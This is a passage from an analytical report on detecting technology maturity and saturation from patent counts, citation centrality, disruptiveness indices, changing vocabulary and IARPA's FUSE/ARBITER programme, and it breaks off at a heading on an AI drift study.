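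*Technology life cycle analysis method based on patent documents* (2013) estimates a technology's stage by comparing its patents with those of training technologies whose stages are already known. The method computes a set of patent indicators for each stage of the training technologies, then computes the same indicators for the technology in question. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training example with the most similar values and copies its label. For example, if the new technology's patents most resemble those of an older technology during its growth stage, the method classifies the new technology as being in its growth stage.

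A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new technology the label of the most similar example in its training set, even if nothing there behaves like it, so the analyst has to check how far away that example was. Any error in the stage assigned to that example also carries over to the new technology.

Other studies measured how widely a technology's patents spread across patent offices' categories. Rao–Stirling diversity, a standard measure of this spread, combines the number of categories, how evenly the patents are distributed among them, and how different the categories are from each other. Leydesdorff and colleagues found that this measure rose and fell in cycles for nine solar-cell materials, and suggested that the cycles could mark stages of the life cycle. *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* (2015) then examined the three components separately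 and traced the cycles entirely to the number of categories. A simple count of categories would have done as well, and that count probably depends in part on the number of patents.

The best-documented test of accuracy comes from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In *Detecting technological maturity from bibliometric patterns*, Cauthen, Rai and colleagues trained a neural network on yearly publication counts for 22 technologies to distinguish emergent technologies from growing ones by the shape of the series. On six technologies not used in training, its accuracy averaged 84.6 per cent and ranged from 58.3 to 100 per cent. The lowest figure is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common labels.

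Twenty-two examples are very few for a neural network, so Cauthen and colleagues made artificial ones by taking weighted averages of the real curves. Average accuracy rose to 90.4 per cent, with a range of 83.3 to 100. The best rival method they cite reached 85.7 per cent. Only the version with artificial examples beats that figure, and with six test technologies, a single easier or harder case could reverse the order. Averaging existing curves also cannot produce a kind of history that none of the 22 technologies had.

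The more serious limitation for this report is that the classifier has only two labels, emergence and growth, so it cannot identify saturation. The move from emergence to growth is also easier to see in publication counts, because they rise from a few a year to hundreds. Saturation would have to appear as a gradual flattening, which can look much like a temporary lull.

### From science to patents to news

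Watts and Porter's sequence from science papers to news is attractive because it could give early warning, which would be more valuable than accurate classification alone. In what they call the "clean" case, a topic rises and then declines in fundamental research, and the other kinds of document later repeat the pattern. A fall in science papers would then come years before a fall in patents.

Järvenpää and colleagues tested the order on three technologies with unambiguous names. They searched headlines and titles in four databases up to 2008 and noted the year each technology first appeared.

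| Technology | Science papers | Engineering papers | US patents | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cladding | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Blue LED | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |
| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |

Only laser cladding followed the predicted order. Journalists wrote about blue LEDs five years before the first US patent with the term in its title, because people wanted a blue LED long before anyone could make a good one. Biodiesel appeared in the scientific and general press in the same year. It was as much a political subject as a technical one. In its busiest year, the news database held 3,496 items about it, compared with 391 in the engineering database.

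Järvenpää and colleagues conclude that the sequence may hold for technologies that begin in science, and that the order can be established only afterwards. They studied only three technologies, and the database has few old newspapers, which may have made some news coverage seem to start later than it did. The test also covers only first appearances, so it doesn't show whether the declines come in order, which a forecaster of saturation needs to know.

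News items about blue LEDs rose steeply, levelled off for about five years and then rose steeply again. An analyst who required three flat years before reporting saturation would have reported it during that pause.

### How two old forecasts turned out

Many studies have fitted growth curves to document counts, but few have gone back to check the results. Daim, Rueda and colleagues (2006), in *Forecasting emerging technologies*, combined counts of papers and patents with growth curves, scenarios and comparisons with older technologies to forecast fuel cells, food safety and optical storage. They regarded the three applications as support for the approach, but forecasts can only be tested against later events. Optical discs later lost most of their market to streaming and flash memory, which would have been hard to foresee from patents on optical discs.

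In *A foresight based on scientific indicators*, Daim and Jordan (2008) searched patents on fuel cells and lithium batteries, compared how quickly the two technologies were developing, and predicted that small fuel cells would replace the lithium batteries in laptops. Laptops still run on lithium batteries. There were reasons for doubt at the time. *Analyzing the Direct Methanol Fuel Cell technology in portable applications* puts shipments of portable fuel cells in 2008 at about 9,000 units, after decades of development, while manufacturers sold more than 100 million laptops that year. The patents were good evidence that companies were working on fuel cells, but the prediction also required lithium batteries to improve too slowly to keep their place.

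A forecast about hydrogen provides a test of the logistic method. In *Technology forecasting of new clean energy*, Chen, Chen and Lee (2010) fitted logistic curves to counts of papers and US patents. They found that fuel cells, which turn hydrogen or similar fuels into electricity, were mature or close to it, but that methods of generating and storing hydrogen were not. Their 2011 paper, *Technology forecasting and patent strategy of hydrogen energy and fuel cell technologies*, stated without qualification that fuel cells had reached maturity, and advised companies to concentrate on licensing, niche inventions and making sure they did not infringe others' patents.

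Patent filings support the judgement on generating hydrogen but contradict the one on fuel cells. A joint study by the European Patent Office (EPO) and the International Renewable Energy Agency found that filings on making hydrogen by splitting water with electricity had grown by an average of 18 per cent a year since 2005. Patenting of hydrogen fuel cells grew strongly between 2001 and 2005, and again from 2015 to 2020. Toyota, one of the most active applicants, put its first mass-market fuel-cell car on sale in Japan in December 2014. If a field is mature once it has passed half its ceiling, as in the scheme above, the number of new patents should have been falling during those years.

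Chen and colleagues made their forecast during a lull between two booms, and the fuel-cell counts of 2010 gave no way to tell whether the lull was temporary. Their logistic curve could represent only one boom. Maghsoudi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which assumes a single peak in yearly patenting and may fail for technologies that develop in several waves.

These checks are too few to give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and they cover only a narrow group of energy technologies. A proper test would gather every such forecast published before, say, 2012 and score them all by the same rule.

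### Why counts follow money, fashion and strategy

Research needs funding, so publication counts tend to rise and fall with budgets. *Introducing time delay in the evolution of new technology* attributes the unprecedented growth of nanotechnology as a scientific field in 2000 to the funding that President Clinton offered in the United States, which Europe, Japan, China and Russia followed with their own programmes. It then uses logistic curves to forecast the field from the money invested and the number of publications. If publication counts depend on funding, a curve fitted to them is largely a forecast of government spending.

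Climate policy probably had a similar influence on hydrogen. According to IEA's *Hydrogen patents indicate shift towards clean technologies such as electrolysis*, technologies motivated by concern about climate change made up nearly 80 per cent of patents on hydrogen production in 2020. An analyst extrapolating from the patent record could not have included the political interest that encouraged this work, because it lay outside that record. Papers on a technology close to its physical limits can likewise keep appearing for years if a government keeps funding them, and a promising technology can look saturated after a budget cut.

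Companies file patents for commercial reasons, which distorts the counts in ways beyond the blocking patents and legal surges already described. Järvenpää and colleagues note that industries differ in how readily they patent, depending on how much cheaper it is to copy an invention than to make one. Citing earlier work, they also warn that patent figures understate how many small firms innovate and overstate innovation among firms that collaborate on research. If these biases stay constant, the trend can still be right even when the level is wrong, but they matter a great deal when the mix of firms changes, as it usually does when large companies take over a field that start-ups began.

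Counting every document in a patent family separately can make a change in filing strategy look like a change in research. Maghsoudi and colleagues counted this way because each document has its own legal scope. Under this rule, a company that used to file each invention in two countries and now files in six appears to have tripled its output.

Filing subsidies also affect patent counts. In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the middle of that year. Chinese organisations are prominent among the holders of IoT patents, and the yearly count in Maghsoudi and colleagues' data peaked in 2021. Several other things changed at about the same time, so the subsidy change may have had little to do with the peak, but an analyst would have to rule it out before reading the peak as a technical limit.

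### Performance that improves without more patents

The most direct evidence on whether counts track performance comes from Magee's group at MIT. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* reports that Magee and colleagues (2016) compared patent counts over time with measured technical performance and found that performance kept improving exponentially even where patent counts did not grow exponentially.

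Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production brings the same percentage improvement. If production grows exponentially, doublings come at regular intervals and the technology improves by a steady percentage a year, so Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law give the same forecast. Suppose that patents measured experience in the same way, and that a field had 1,000 patents and added 1,000 more each year. Its total would double in one year, then again in two years, then in four, then in eight. If each doubling brought the same gain, the yearly improvement would soon dwindle. Surprisingly, Magee and colleagues found that improvement instead continued at a steady percentage a year.

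A forecaster can therefore easily mistake a levelling-off in patents for saturation. However, all 28 domains in Magee's data were still improving, so the data cannot show whether patenting also levels off, earlier or later, when a technology stops improving.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* suggests that long-run improvement is independent of "effort" variables such as the total number of patents, which goes a little further than the finding supports. A company can spend more on research without filing more patents, and the finding doesn't show what would happen if people stopped working on a technology altogether. Christensen's disk-drive components stalled where firms cut their funding, which is a reason to think that effort matters. The finding does show that the number of patents is a poor measure of effort, or at least of the part that makes a technology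 better. It is also a weak guide to which technologies improve fastest, and researchers have had more success with citations between patents.

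## Citations between patents and between papers

US patent applicants must disclose the earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and examiners usually add more. These citations link more than five million US patents granted since 1976 into a single network. Magee's group at MIT has used them to estimate how fast technologies improve, and has compared its estimates with measured performance more thoroughly than other researchers working from patents.

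### Collecting a technology's patents

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, studied 28 technological domains. Because keyword searches are unreliable, they relied on the judgement of patent examiners for the final selection of patents. Until 2015 the US patent office classified each patent under two systems, its own and an international one, and often gave it several classes in each. Together, the two systems record what an invention does and what knowledge it uses, which together define a domain.

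The analyst starts with a rough keyword search and finds the US class and the international class that best match the results. The domain consists of every patent in both classes. The milling machine domain, for example, contains the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. MIT News put the total for the 28 domains at more than 500,000 patents.

Two people who choose the same pair of classes get the same patents, so the search is repeatable. But the US patent office has stopped classifying new inventions under its own system, so the method in its original form cannot collect recent patents.

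### Measuring how fast it improved

The group then needed a performance record for each domain. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides these records and adds two more, for magnetic materials and hybrid corn. Each record tracks a quantity that matters to buyers, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram or the solar capacity a dollar buys. The 30 records contain 398 measurements, from 5 for fuel cells to 35 for solar panels.

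The group assumes that performance grows exponentially:

Q(t) = Q₀ × exp(k(t − t₀))

Here Q₀ is the performance in a starting year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale the formula gives a straight line with slope k, so the researchers fitted a line to each record and read off the slope. They quote k as a percentage, so the value of 0.363 for computer processors becomes 36.3 per cent a year, but the formula gives growth of 44 per cent a year at that value. The difference is negligible for technologies that improve slowly and becomes large as k rises.

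They fitted the line only to record-breaking measurements. That is sensible for tracking the best available technology, but it hides saturation. A technology that stops improving sets no new records, so its series ends and the slope reflects only the years when it was improving.

### Which features of patents go with fast improvement

Benson and Magee calculated ten features of each domain's patents and compared them with the domains' improvement rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relation.

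| Feature of the domain's patents | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average publication date of the patents they cite | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average citations received in total | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations received within three years | 0.39 | 0.039 |
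| Share of patents cited more than 20 times | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Share of citations that go to other domains | 0.11 | 0.567 |

The strongest feature combines importance (later inventors cite the patents often) with immediacy (they do so soon). On its own it accounts for 53 to 58 per cent of the variance in improvement rate, depending on whether one uses Benson and Magee's reported regression or squares their correlation. Although they tried ten features, the p-value is small enough to make luck a very unlikely explanation. They also randomly split the 28 domains in half ten times, and the correlation barely changed from one half to another.

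Benson and Magee were surprised to find that close links to science did not go with faster improvement. The number of patents was not reliably related to improvement either, with a correlation of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.085 (0.095 in one sentence of the paper), which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Patent counts may still matter, since with 28 domains this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2015), Benson notes that 3-D printing, with 300 to 500 patents, improved about as fast as semiconductors, with about 150,000.

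Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, replaced one figure and one table, and changed a correlation from 0.39 to 0.38. That correlation belongs to the share of patents cited more than 20 times, so the result for patent counts stands. The new table matters more than it seems to, because it contains the formula that a forecaster would use:

k = −31.197 + 0.0155 × average publication year + 0.141 × average citations within three years

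The average domain in the study has a publication year of 2000.7 and 2.96 early citations, which gives k = 0.23, the same as the average measured rate. The original table rounded 0.0155 to 0.02, which would make the average domain improve by about 930 per cent a year.

### From citation counts to centrality

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) looked for a predictor that would be more stable across technologies and over time. They chose centrality, which takes account of a patent's place in the whole citation network.

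Citations form paths from older patents to newer ones, and the measure counts how many of these paths pass through each patent. If 4 chains of citations lead to a patent and 5 lead onwards from it, the patent lies on 4 × 5 = 20 paths. A patent on many paths connects a large body of earlier work to a large body of later work.

Raw path counts are hard to compare, because old patents have had longer to collect citations and some industries cite more than others. So the researchers made 1,000 shuffled copies of the network. Suppose patent A cites B and patent C cites D. In a shuffled copy, A may cite D and C may cite B, if A and C date from the same year, B and D do too, and the technical fields match. Every patent keeps the number and age of its citations, but the connections become random. The researchers then measured how far each patent's real path count was above or below its average in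 the shuffled copies, and ranked it against other patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their preferred predictor is the average centrality of the patents that a domain's patents *cite*. An analyst can calculate this as soon as a new patent appears, whereas counting its early citations means waiting three years. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, give the resulting formula. Apart from a small correction factor, it is

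k = exp(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97)

An average centrality of 0.5 gives an improvement rate of about 16 per cent a year, and 0.6 gives about 29 per cent. Triulzi and colleagues suggest that central technologies improve faster because they can draw on advances made elsewhere.

Centrality accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement rates across the 30 domains. This matches Benson and Magee's two-feature formula, but centrality is a more stable predictor. Triulzi and colleagues checked this by cross-validation, fitting a formula to 15 domains picked at random and predicting the rates of the other 15, 100 times for each candidate predictor. They then repeated the test for each year from 1975 to 2015, using only the patents available at the time and leaving out domains with fewer than 100. Centrality had the highest and steadiest correlation with the true rates.

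The test shows that the formula works for technologies that weren't used to fit it, and that older patents would have worked nearly as well as newer ones. Because each technology had only one measured rate, whatever year the patents came from, the test doesn't show that the formula can predict a change in that rate.

For individual technologies the estimates are rough. Triulzi and Magee list the measured and estimated rates side by side, and some of the misses are large:

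| Domain | Measured k | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Superconductors | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| Aircraft | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

Across all 30, the typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and nine are off by a factor of more than two. If a slowdown means the improvement rate halves, the method's typical error for a single technology is about as large as the change it is meant to detect. The method might still detect a slowdown if its error for each technology stays the same over time, but nobody knows whether the error is constant.

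### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied a version of this method to nearly the whole US patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They used the centrality of a domain's own patents three years after grant, instead of the centrality of the patents it cites, and refitted the formula to the same 30 technologies. They took every pair of one US class and one international class and examined the patents assigned to both, rather than starting from a technology and looking for its classes.

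Many pairs of US and international patent classes have nothing in common. Of the 5,083,263 patents, 9,282 belong to the US class for image projectors and 5,147 to the international class for electrical switchboards. If examiners assigned classes at random, about 9 patents would be in both. Only 2 were, so Singh and colleagues discarded the pair as noise. The US class for internal-combustion engines and its international counterpart share 20,575 patents, which clearly describe one technology. After assigning each patent to the pair of its classes with the largest overlap and dropping groups of fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 domains that cover 97 per cent of the patents.

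The estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 per cent, for software that manages computer networks. MIT News gave a slightly different range, 2 to 216 per cent, when the study appeared in a journal. More than four-fifths of domains improve by less than 25 per cent a year, and the 20 fastest are all software.

The software figures are the least trustworthy. The fastest measured rate among the 30 training technologies was 65 per cent, for optical telecommunications, so the top estimate is far outside the range of the data supporting the formula. Taken literally, k = 2.288 means that performance grows almost tenfold every year. The closest technology to software among the 30 is electronic computation, and the earlier formula, based on cited patents, overestimated its rate threefold. Singh and colleagues explain that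 researchers have rarely measured software performance. An estimate from patents would therefore be valuable, but one can't check it.

Singh and colleagues also found that a domain's size explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in improvement rates, and argue from this that effort within a field matters less than advances elsewhere. But they estimated those rates from centrality, and the shuffling procedure had already removed much of the effect of the number of patents in a field. The earlier comparison with measured rates is better evidence, but it is inconclusive.

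Rezazadegan and colleagues applied that earlier formula to nearly 20,000 artificial intelligence patents granted up to 2020. Among techniques, rule-based machine learning, in which a program finds many local rules instead of one overall model, had the highest estimated rate. Neural networks and deep learning came out below average, and the researchers warned that the growing need for computing power could hold deep learning back. Among applications, programs that generate text had the highest rate. The researchers took the boom in such programs as support for the method, but the programs behind the boom are deep-learning systems. The estimates therefore ranked a technique below average and its best-known product first, and deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since then.

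### A method that assumes a constant rate

All these studies treat k, the improvement rate in the formula for Q(t), as constant over a domain's whole history. The method can therefore show that batteries improve more slowly than memory chips, but not that batteries improve more slowly than they used to. Singh and colleagues describe k as constant "at least to a good approximation", and the long-run exponential records discussed earlier give some support for this.

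The aircraft comparison depends on this assumption. The performance data run from 1926 to 1975, but the patents date from 1976 onwards, so matching them makes sense only if the rate of progress did not change between the two periods. It may well have changed, since airliners stopped getting faster during the 1960s.

Benson and Magee tested their method over time, but this was not a test of forecasting. They recalculated their features from shorter sets of patents that ended as early as 2001, and the two best features still correlated with the improvement rates. They describe the method as consistent for 12 years into the future. However, they used the same 28 improvement rates in every comparison, so the result shows that the ranking of technologies held steady. They also remark that none of their fast-improving domains had appreciably slowed, so their data can't be used to train a method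 to recognize such a slowdown.

Some features would mislead an analyst who tracked them over time. If a field has produced the same number of patents every year since 1976, the average publication year of its patents advances by half a year annually. Benson and Magee's formula adds 0.0155 to k for each year the average advances, so the estimated rate rises by nearly 8 percentage points in a decade, though nothing about the field has changed. Centrality avoids this problem because it ranks patents only against others from the same year. But the average rank over all patents is then always one half, so the estimates would not change if every technology slowed down together.

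Centrality might still contain a usable signal. If the relation between centrality and improvement rate across technologies also held within a single technology over time, average centrality would fall by 0.11 when the improvement rate halved. With 100 new patents a year, chance moves the yearly average by only about 0.03, so the fall would be noticeable within a year or two. The same change can take one or two decades to detect in performance data.

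Whether patent centrality falls when a technology's progress slows needs testing. People tend to live longer in countries with more doctors per person, but a country's life expectancy will not necessarily drop the year after some of its doctors emigrate. Similarly, memory chips may have both central patents and rapid progress because of lasting properties, such as how well the technology responds to miniaturisation. In that case, their patents could stay central after progress had stalled.

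There seems to be no published test of whether centrality changes when a technology's improvement rate changes. The closest work is a study of hydrogen patents by Dekker, Christopoulos and McGregor (2025), *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production*. They reason that if the structure of the citation network determines a constant improvement rate, the network must keep reproducing that structure as it grows. One could search for slowdowns by looking for domains where the structure stops reproducing itself, then checking whether performance changed too. This would require technologies whose change of pace can be reliably dated, and the classifications that patents had at the time. Singh and colleagues used current classifications, which examiners revise with hindsight.

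### The age of the patents that inventors cite

People use an older measure, technology cycle time, to follow a single technology over time. It is the median age of the earlier patents that a patent cites. If a patent cites others that are 3, 4, 6, 11 and 20 years old, its cycle time is 6 years. The idea is that inventors in a fast-moving field build on recent work, so a lengthening cycle time would suggest that the field is slowing down. Benson and Magee found that domains that cited older patents improved more slowly, which supports the idea for comparisons between technologies.

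In 1999, Kayal and Waters tested the measure on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, and concluded that it reflected the pace of progress. Superconductors suit such a test because they have an obvious performance indicator, the temperature below which they superconduct, and because the pace of progress changed abruptly. The record had stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. In 1986 researchers discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors, and by 1987 the record was 93 degrees. Of the 30 technologies in Triulzi and Magee's data, superconductors fit a constant exponential rate of improvement worst.

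Unlike centrality, cycle time has passed a test on a change of pace, but the test covered only one technology and a sudden acceleration. Inventors who worked on the new ceramics had to cite recent patents because there were no old ones on the subject. A technology approaching its limits has no such break, and its inventors may keep citing recent patents for small refinements. The signal also arrived late, because the United States did not then publish patent applications before granting them. The first patents on the new materials became public well after newspapers had reported the discovery.

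Cycle time also depends on how many patents there are to cite. If inventors cited earlier patents in their field at random, the median age of the cited patents would equal the time it took for the total number of patents to double, because half of the patents are younger than that. A field whose total grows by 10 per cent a year would have a cycle time of about 7 years, and one that grows by 5 per cent would have a cycle time of about 14. Real inventors do not choose at random, but cycle time still tends to lengthen when companies file fewer patents, whatever the reason, so it has the same weaknesses as patent counts.

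### Disruptiveness

Citation counts measure how much later inventors used an invention, but not whether it replaced earlier work or refined it. Funk and Owen-Smith's *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* argues that this makes the counts ambiguous, and proposes an index that distinguishes the two cases. Later inventors should cite a patent without the patents it built on if it made them obsolete, and cite both if it refined them.

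Take a patent P and ten later patents that cite P, or the patents P cites, or both. Say that six cite only P, three cite both P and its predecessors, and one cites only the predecessors. The index is the number that cite only P, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total:

(6 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.3

A patent's CD index runs from −1, when all the later patents that cite it also cite the earlier patents it builds on, to 1, when they all cite it but none of those earlier patents. The same calculation works for scientific papers.

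A steady fall in the index could mean that a field is maturing and new work mostly refines the old. Park, Leahey and Funk reported such a fall across nearly all of science and technology in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations in the five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010 the average index for papers fell by 92 per cent in the social sciences and by almost 100 per cent in the physical sciences. For patents it fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the average fell because the amount of other work grew.

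Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing data had produced the decline. If the database has lost P's reference list, P appears to have no predecessors, all nine patents that cite it count as citing P alone, and the index jumps from 0.3 to 1. Old records lack references more often than new ones, so the average starts out too high and falls as record-keeping improves. Holst and colleagues add that the problem was hard to see because the software behind the original charts had left out the documents that scored exactly 1. Macher, Rutzer and Weder found a related fault in the patent data, which begin in 1976. A patent from 1980 seems to have few predecessors because most of what it cites is older than the database. When they restored the missing citations, much of the decline in patents' disruptiveness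 disappeared.

Petersen and colleagues raised a different objection, that authors cite more works than they used to and longer reference lists alone lower the index. In the example, if three of the six inventors who cited only P had written longer lists that included one of its predecessors, three would cite only P and six would cite both. The index would then be (3 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.3. P's score would change from mildly disruptive to the opposite, though the invention and its number of followers would be the same.

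Park, Leahey and Funk had anticipated the second objection. In the original paper they adjusted the index for the length of reference lists, and compared the real network with randomly rewired ones in which every document kept its number of citations. The index fell further in the real network. In 2025 they replied to Holst and colleagues. They excluded documents without references, used their critics' dataset and preferred version of the index, and still found a statistically significant decline. They also pointed out that this dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs did.

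With millions of documents, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the significance reported in the reply doesn't show that the remaining decline is large. Park, Leahey and Funk do argue that it is large enough to matter, by comparing it with other major changes in science. The corrections probably leave some decline, but one much smaller than the original percentages, especially for patents.

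The dispute matters less for detecting saturation than the fields in which the index fell. Among patents, it fell least in computers and communications, but still by 79 per cent. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the number of transistors on a processor grew at a k of 0.363 from 1972 to 2006, and wireless transmission improved even faster. An analyst who treated falling disruptiveness as a sign of saturation would have wrongly concluded in the 1980s that computing was saturating, and would have had no reason to change that conclusion for the next twenty years.

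## New terms and changing vocabulary

People who work on something new have to name its parts, its problems and the methods that solve them. Before about 2020, few researchers had a name for showing a language model worked examples instead of retraining it. They soon called it "in-context learning", and terms such as "instruction tuning" and "prompt engineering" followed. Most things in an old technology already have names. In 1990, a shopkeeper could describe incandescent lamps in words that customers had known for decades, such as "watts", "filament" and "frosted glass". Press and expert accounts of what a technology is for may also settle as it ages. If technical vocabulary settled whenever performance neared its limit, an analyst could detect saturation by checking when new terms stop appearing, without waiting for citations to accumulate.

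### Counting new concepts

Ting, Accomazzi and colleagues (2025), in *AstroMLab 5*, measured how the vocabulary of astrophysics, an old field, has grown. They used language models to summarise 408,590 papers from 1992 to July 2025 and list about ten key concepts in each. They then merged similar concepts into a vocabulary of 9,999 and dated each concept to the year it had first appeared in at least five papers. New concepts have become rarer, with only 190, about 2 per cent of the vocabulary, dating from 2015 or later.

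Ting and colleagues attribute the decline partly to maturity, since astrophysicists now spend more of their effort connecting established ideas, but they caution that it "does not necessarily indicate reduced innovation". Their merging step can fold a new idea into an older cluster with similar wording, which makes recent years look less inventive than they were. The count also starts high because nearly every concept is new to a database in its first years, so an idea as old as dark matter counts as new in the early 1990s. A later peak, in 2007, occurred because the preprint server began to let authors from other disciplines also list their papers under astrophysics, which added many papers on string theory and quantum gravity.

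Most of the prominent new concepts in astronomy over the past decade came from deep learning, which astronomers borrowed from computer science. Convolutional neural networks, programs that recognise patterns in images, now appear in 1,676 of the papers. A mature field can therefore adopt new vocabulary from outside, and the amount it adopts may have little to do with the field's own limits.

### FUSE and ARBITER

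US intelligence agencies paid for a much larger attempt to detect technical change in text. IARPA (2011), the agencies' research funding body, announced a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, or FUSE, in September of that year. It rested on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that would search the literature in English and Chinese, pick out technical terms that were becoming more common, and show an analyst the evidence for each choice.

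FUSE ran until 2017, and its managers struggled to define success. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, one of whom was the programme's founding manager, recall in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020) that the managers tried several definitions. At one stage they compared the software's rankings with expert opinion, and at another with how often people later used the terms. Rare terms caused trouble, because a term that goes from one mention to three has grown by 200 per cent. The managers eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Meteorologists who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that come. By that standard, a forecast of emerging research should have a precision (the share of alarms that prove correct) of at least 33 per cent and a recall (another name for the hit rate)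 of at least 50 per cent.

The defence company BAE Systems led one FUSE team, which included three universities (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers*, 2012). The team built a system called ARBITER, and Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues explain how it worked in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*.

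ARBITER processed the full text of patents as well as their dates, inventors and citations. It picked out noun phrases that were common in one technical field and rare in general writing, then recorded how authors used each phrase. Phrases such as "we used X for" counted as evidence that people were already using X, and the number of such phrases determined X's maturity score. If a sentence stated that a radio tag contains an antenna, ARBITER marked the antenna as a component. It also recorded when authors contrasted X with other work, called it better than something else, or gave it an abbreviation. The team expected contrasts to become rarer over time, because scientists have to distinguish an unfamiliar idea from existing research only until others accept it. Together with counts of inventors, organisations and citations, these measures gave more than 200 indicators.

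Most indicators were yearly series, which the team reduced to single numbers, such as the slope of a fitted line or the sum of the last three years. A Bayesian network then combined 30 to 50 indicators into a forecast. The network starts with a probability for each possible outcome and updates it with each indicator's value. Links between indicators let it account for evidence that is more informative in combination.

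ARBITER forecast a term's "prominence", a measure of how much its use in patents grew over the next three years. Prominence ran from 0 to 1, with −1 for terms whose use fell. For Chinese patents, the forecasts had an average recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.61. For English patents, recall was 0.49 and precision was apparently 0.52, though the paper doesn't label the latter figure. In both languages, recall was close to the storm forecasters' and precision was well above theirs. Babko-Malaya and colleagues think precision was higher for Chinese patents because a larger share of their terms went on to spread, which made any alarm more likely to be right.

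They also checked the indicators one at a time. For English computer-science patents, the table gives the rank correlation between each indicator and terms' later growth in use. A value of 1 means the indicator and later growth put the terms in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. In the last column, they removed the part of each correlation that a term's past mentions already explained.

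| What ARBITER counted | Correlation with later growth | After allowing for past mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in patent abstracts | 0.52 | – |
| Statements that a technology is useful or in special use | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Maturity score | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Mentions as a component | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Contrasts with other work | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claims that it is better than something | 0.18 | 0.08 |

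A simple count of past mentions was the best predictor, and the wording around a term added a little to it. The indicators correlated at about 0.5 with whether a term's use would grow, but at only about 0.2 with how much it grew among the terms that did. ARBITER was therefore weak at telling a steady rise from an explosive one, which is necessary for detecting acceleration.

ARBITER's maturity score correlated positively with growth, meaning that terms for things inventors were already using tended to spread further. In a trial with data up to 2007, the researchers judged the Linux operating system a widely accepted mature technology and forecast more use of the term by 2010. The forecast gave quantum computing a prominence of zero because the term had rarely appeared in patents, even though it led the ten sample terms in the number of inventors who described their own invention with it.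 Companies have since filed a great many patents on quantum computers. The forecast covered only three years, so it wasn't necessarily wrong, but a company that left the field because of it would have left too early.

ARBITER tracked single terms, so it could lose track of a technology whose name changed. Babko-Malaya and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to track clusters of related terms instead. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes the agency's next programme, which combined software with human judgement. The programme drew on FUSE and recruited more than 10,000 scientists and engineers for a forecasting tournament.

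### How semantic drift works

Semantic drift, the movement of a field's average vector over time, avoids the problem of names by following all of the field's texts. An analyst scales the average vectors of an early and a late period to a length of 1, and the drift is then

drift = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the early and late averages. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is what one gets by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.

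Suppose each text had only two numbers, one for how much it is about building a device and one for how much it is about using it. If the early average is (0.8, 0.6) and the late average is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the drift is 0.04. If all the later texts are only about use, the late average is (0, 1), the cosine is 0.6, and the drift is 0.40. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning.

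The average can keep the same direction while the field changes a good deal. Suppose every early text is at (0.71, 0.71), a mixture of building and using, and the field then splits, with half of the later texts at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). The late average points in the same direction as the early one, so the drift is zero, even though half of the texts are now about building and the other half about using.

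A large drift in vocabulary does not always mean progress either. The vocabulary of texts about jets probably changed a lot once manufacturers turned from speed to fuel economy, and an analyst interested in speed would have taken this as a sign that the technology was still advancing. Vocabulary can also drift because language models now help write many papers.

### A drift study of AI

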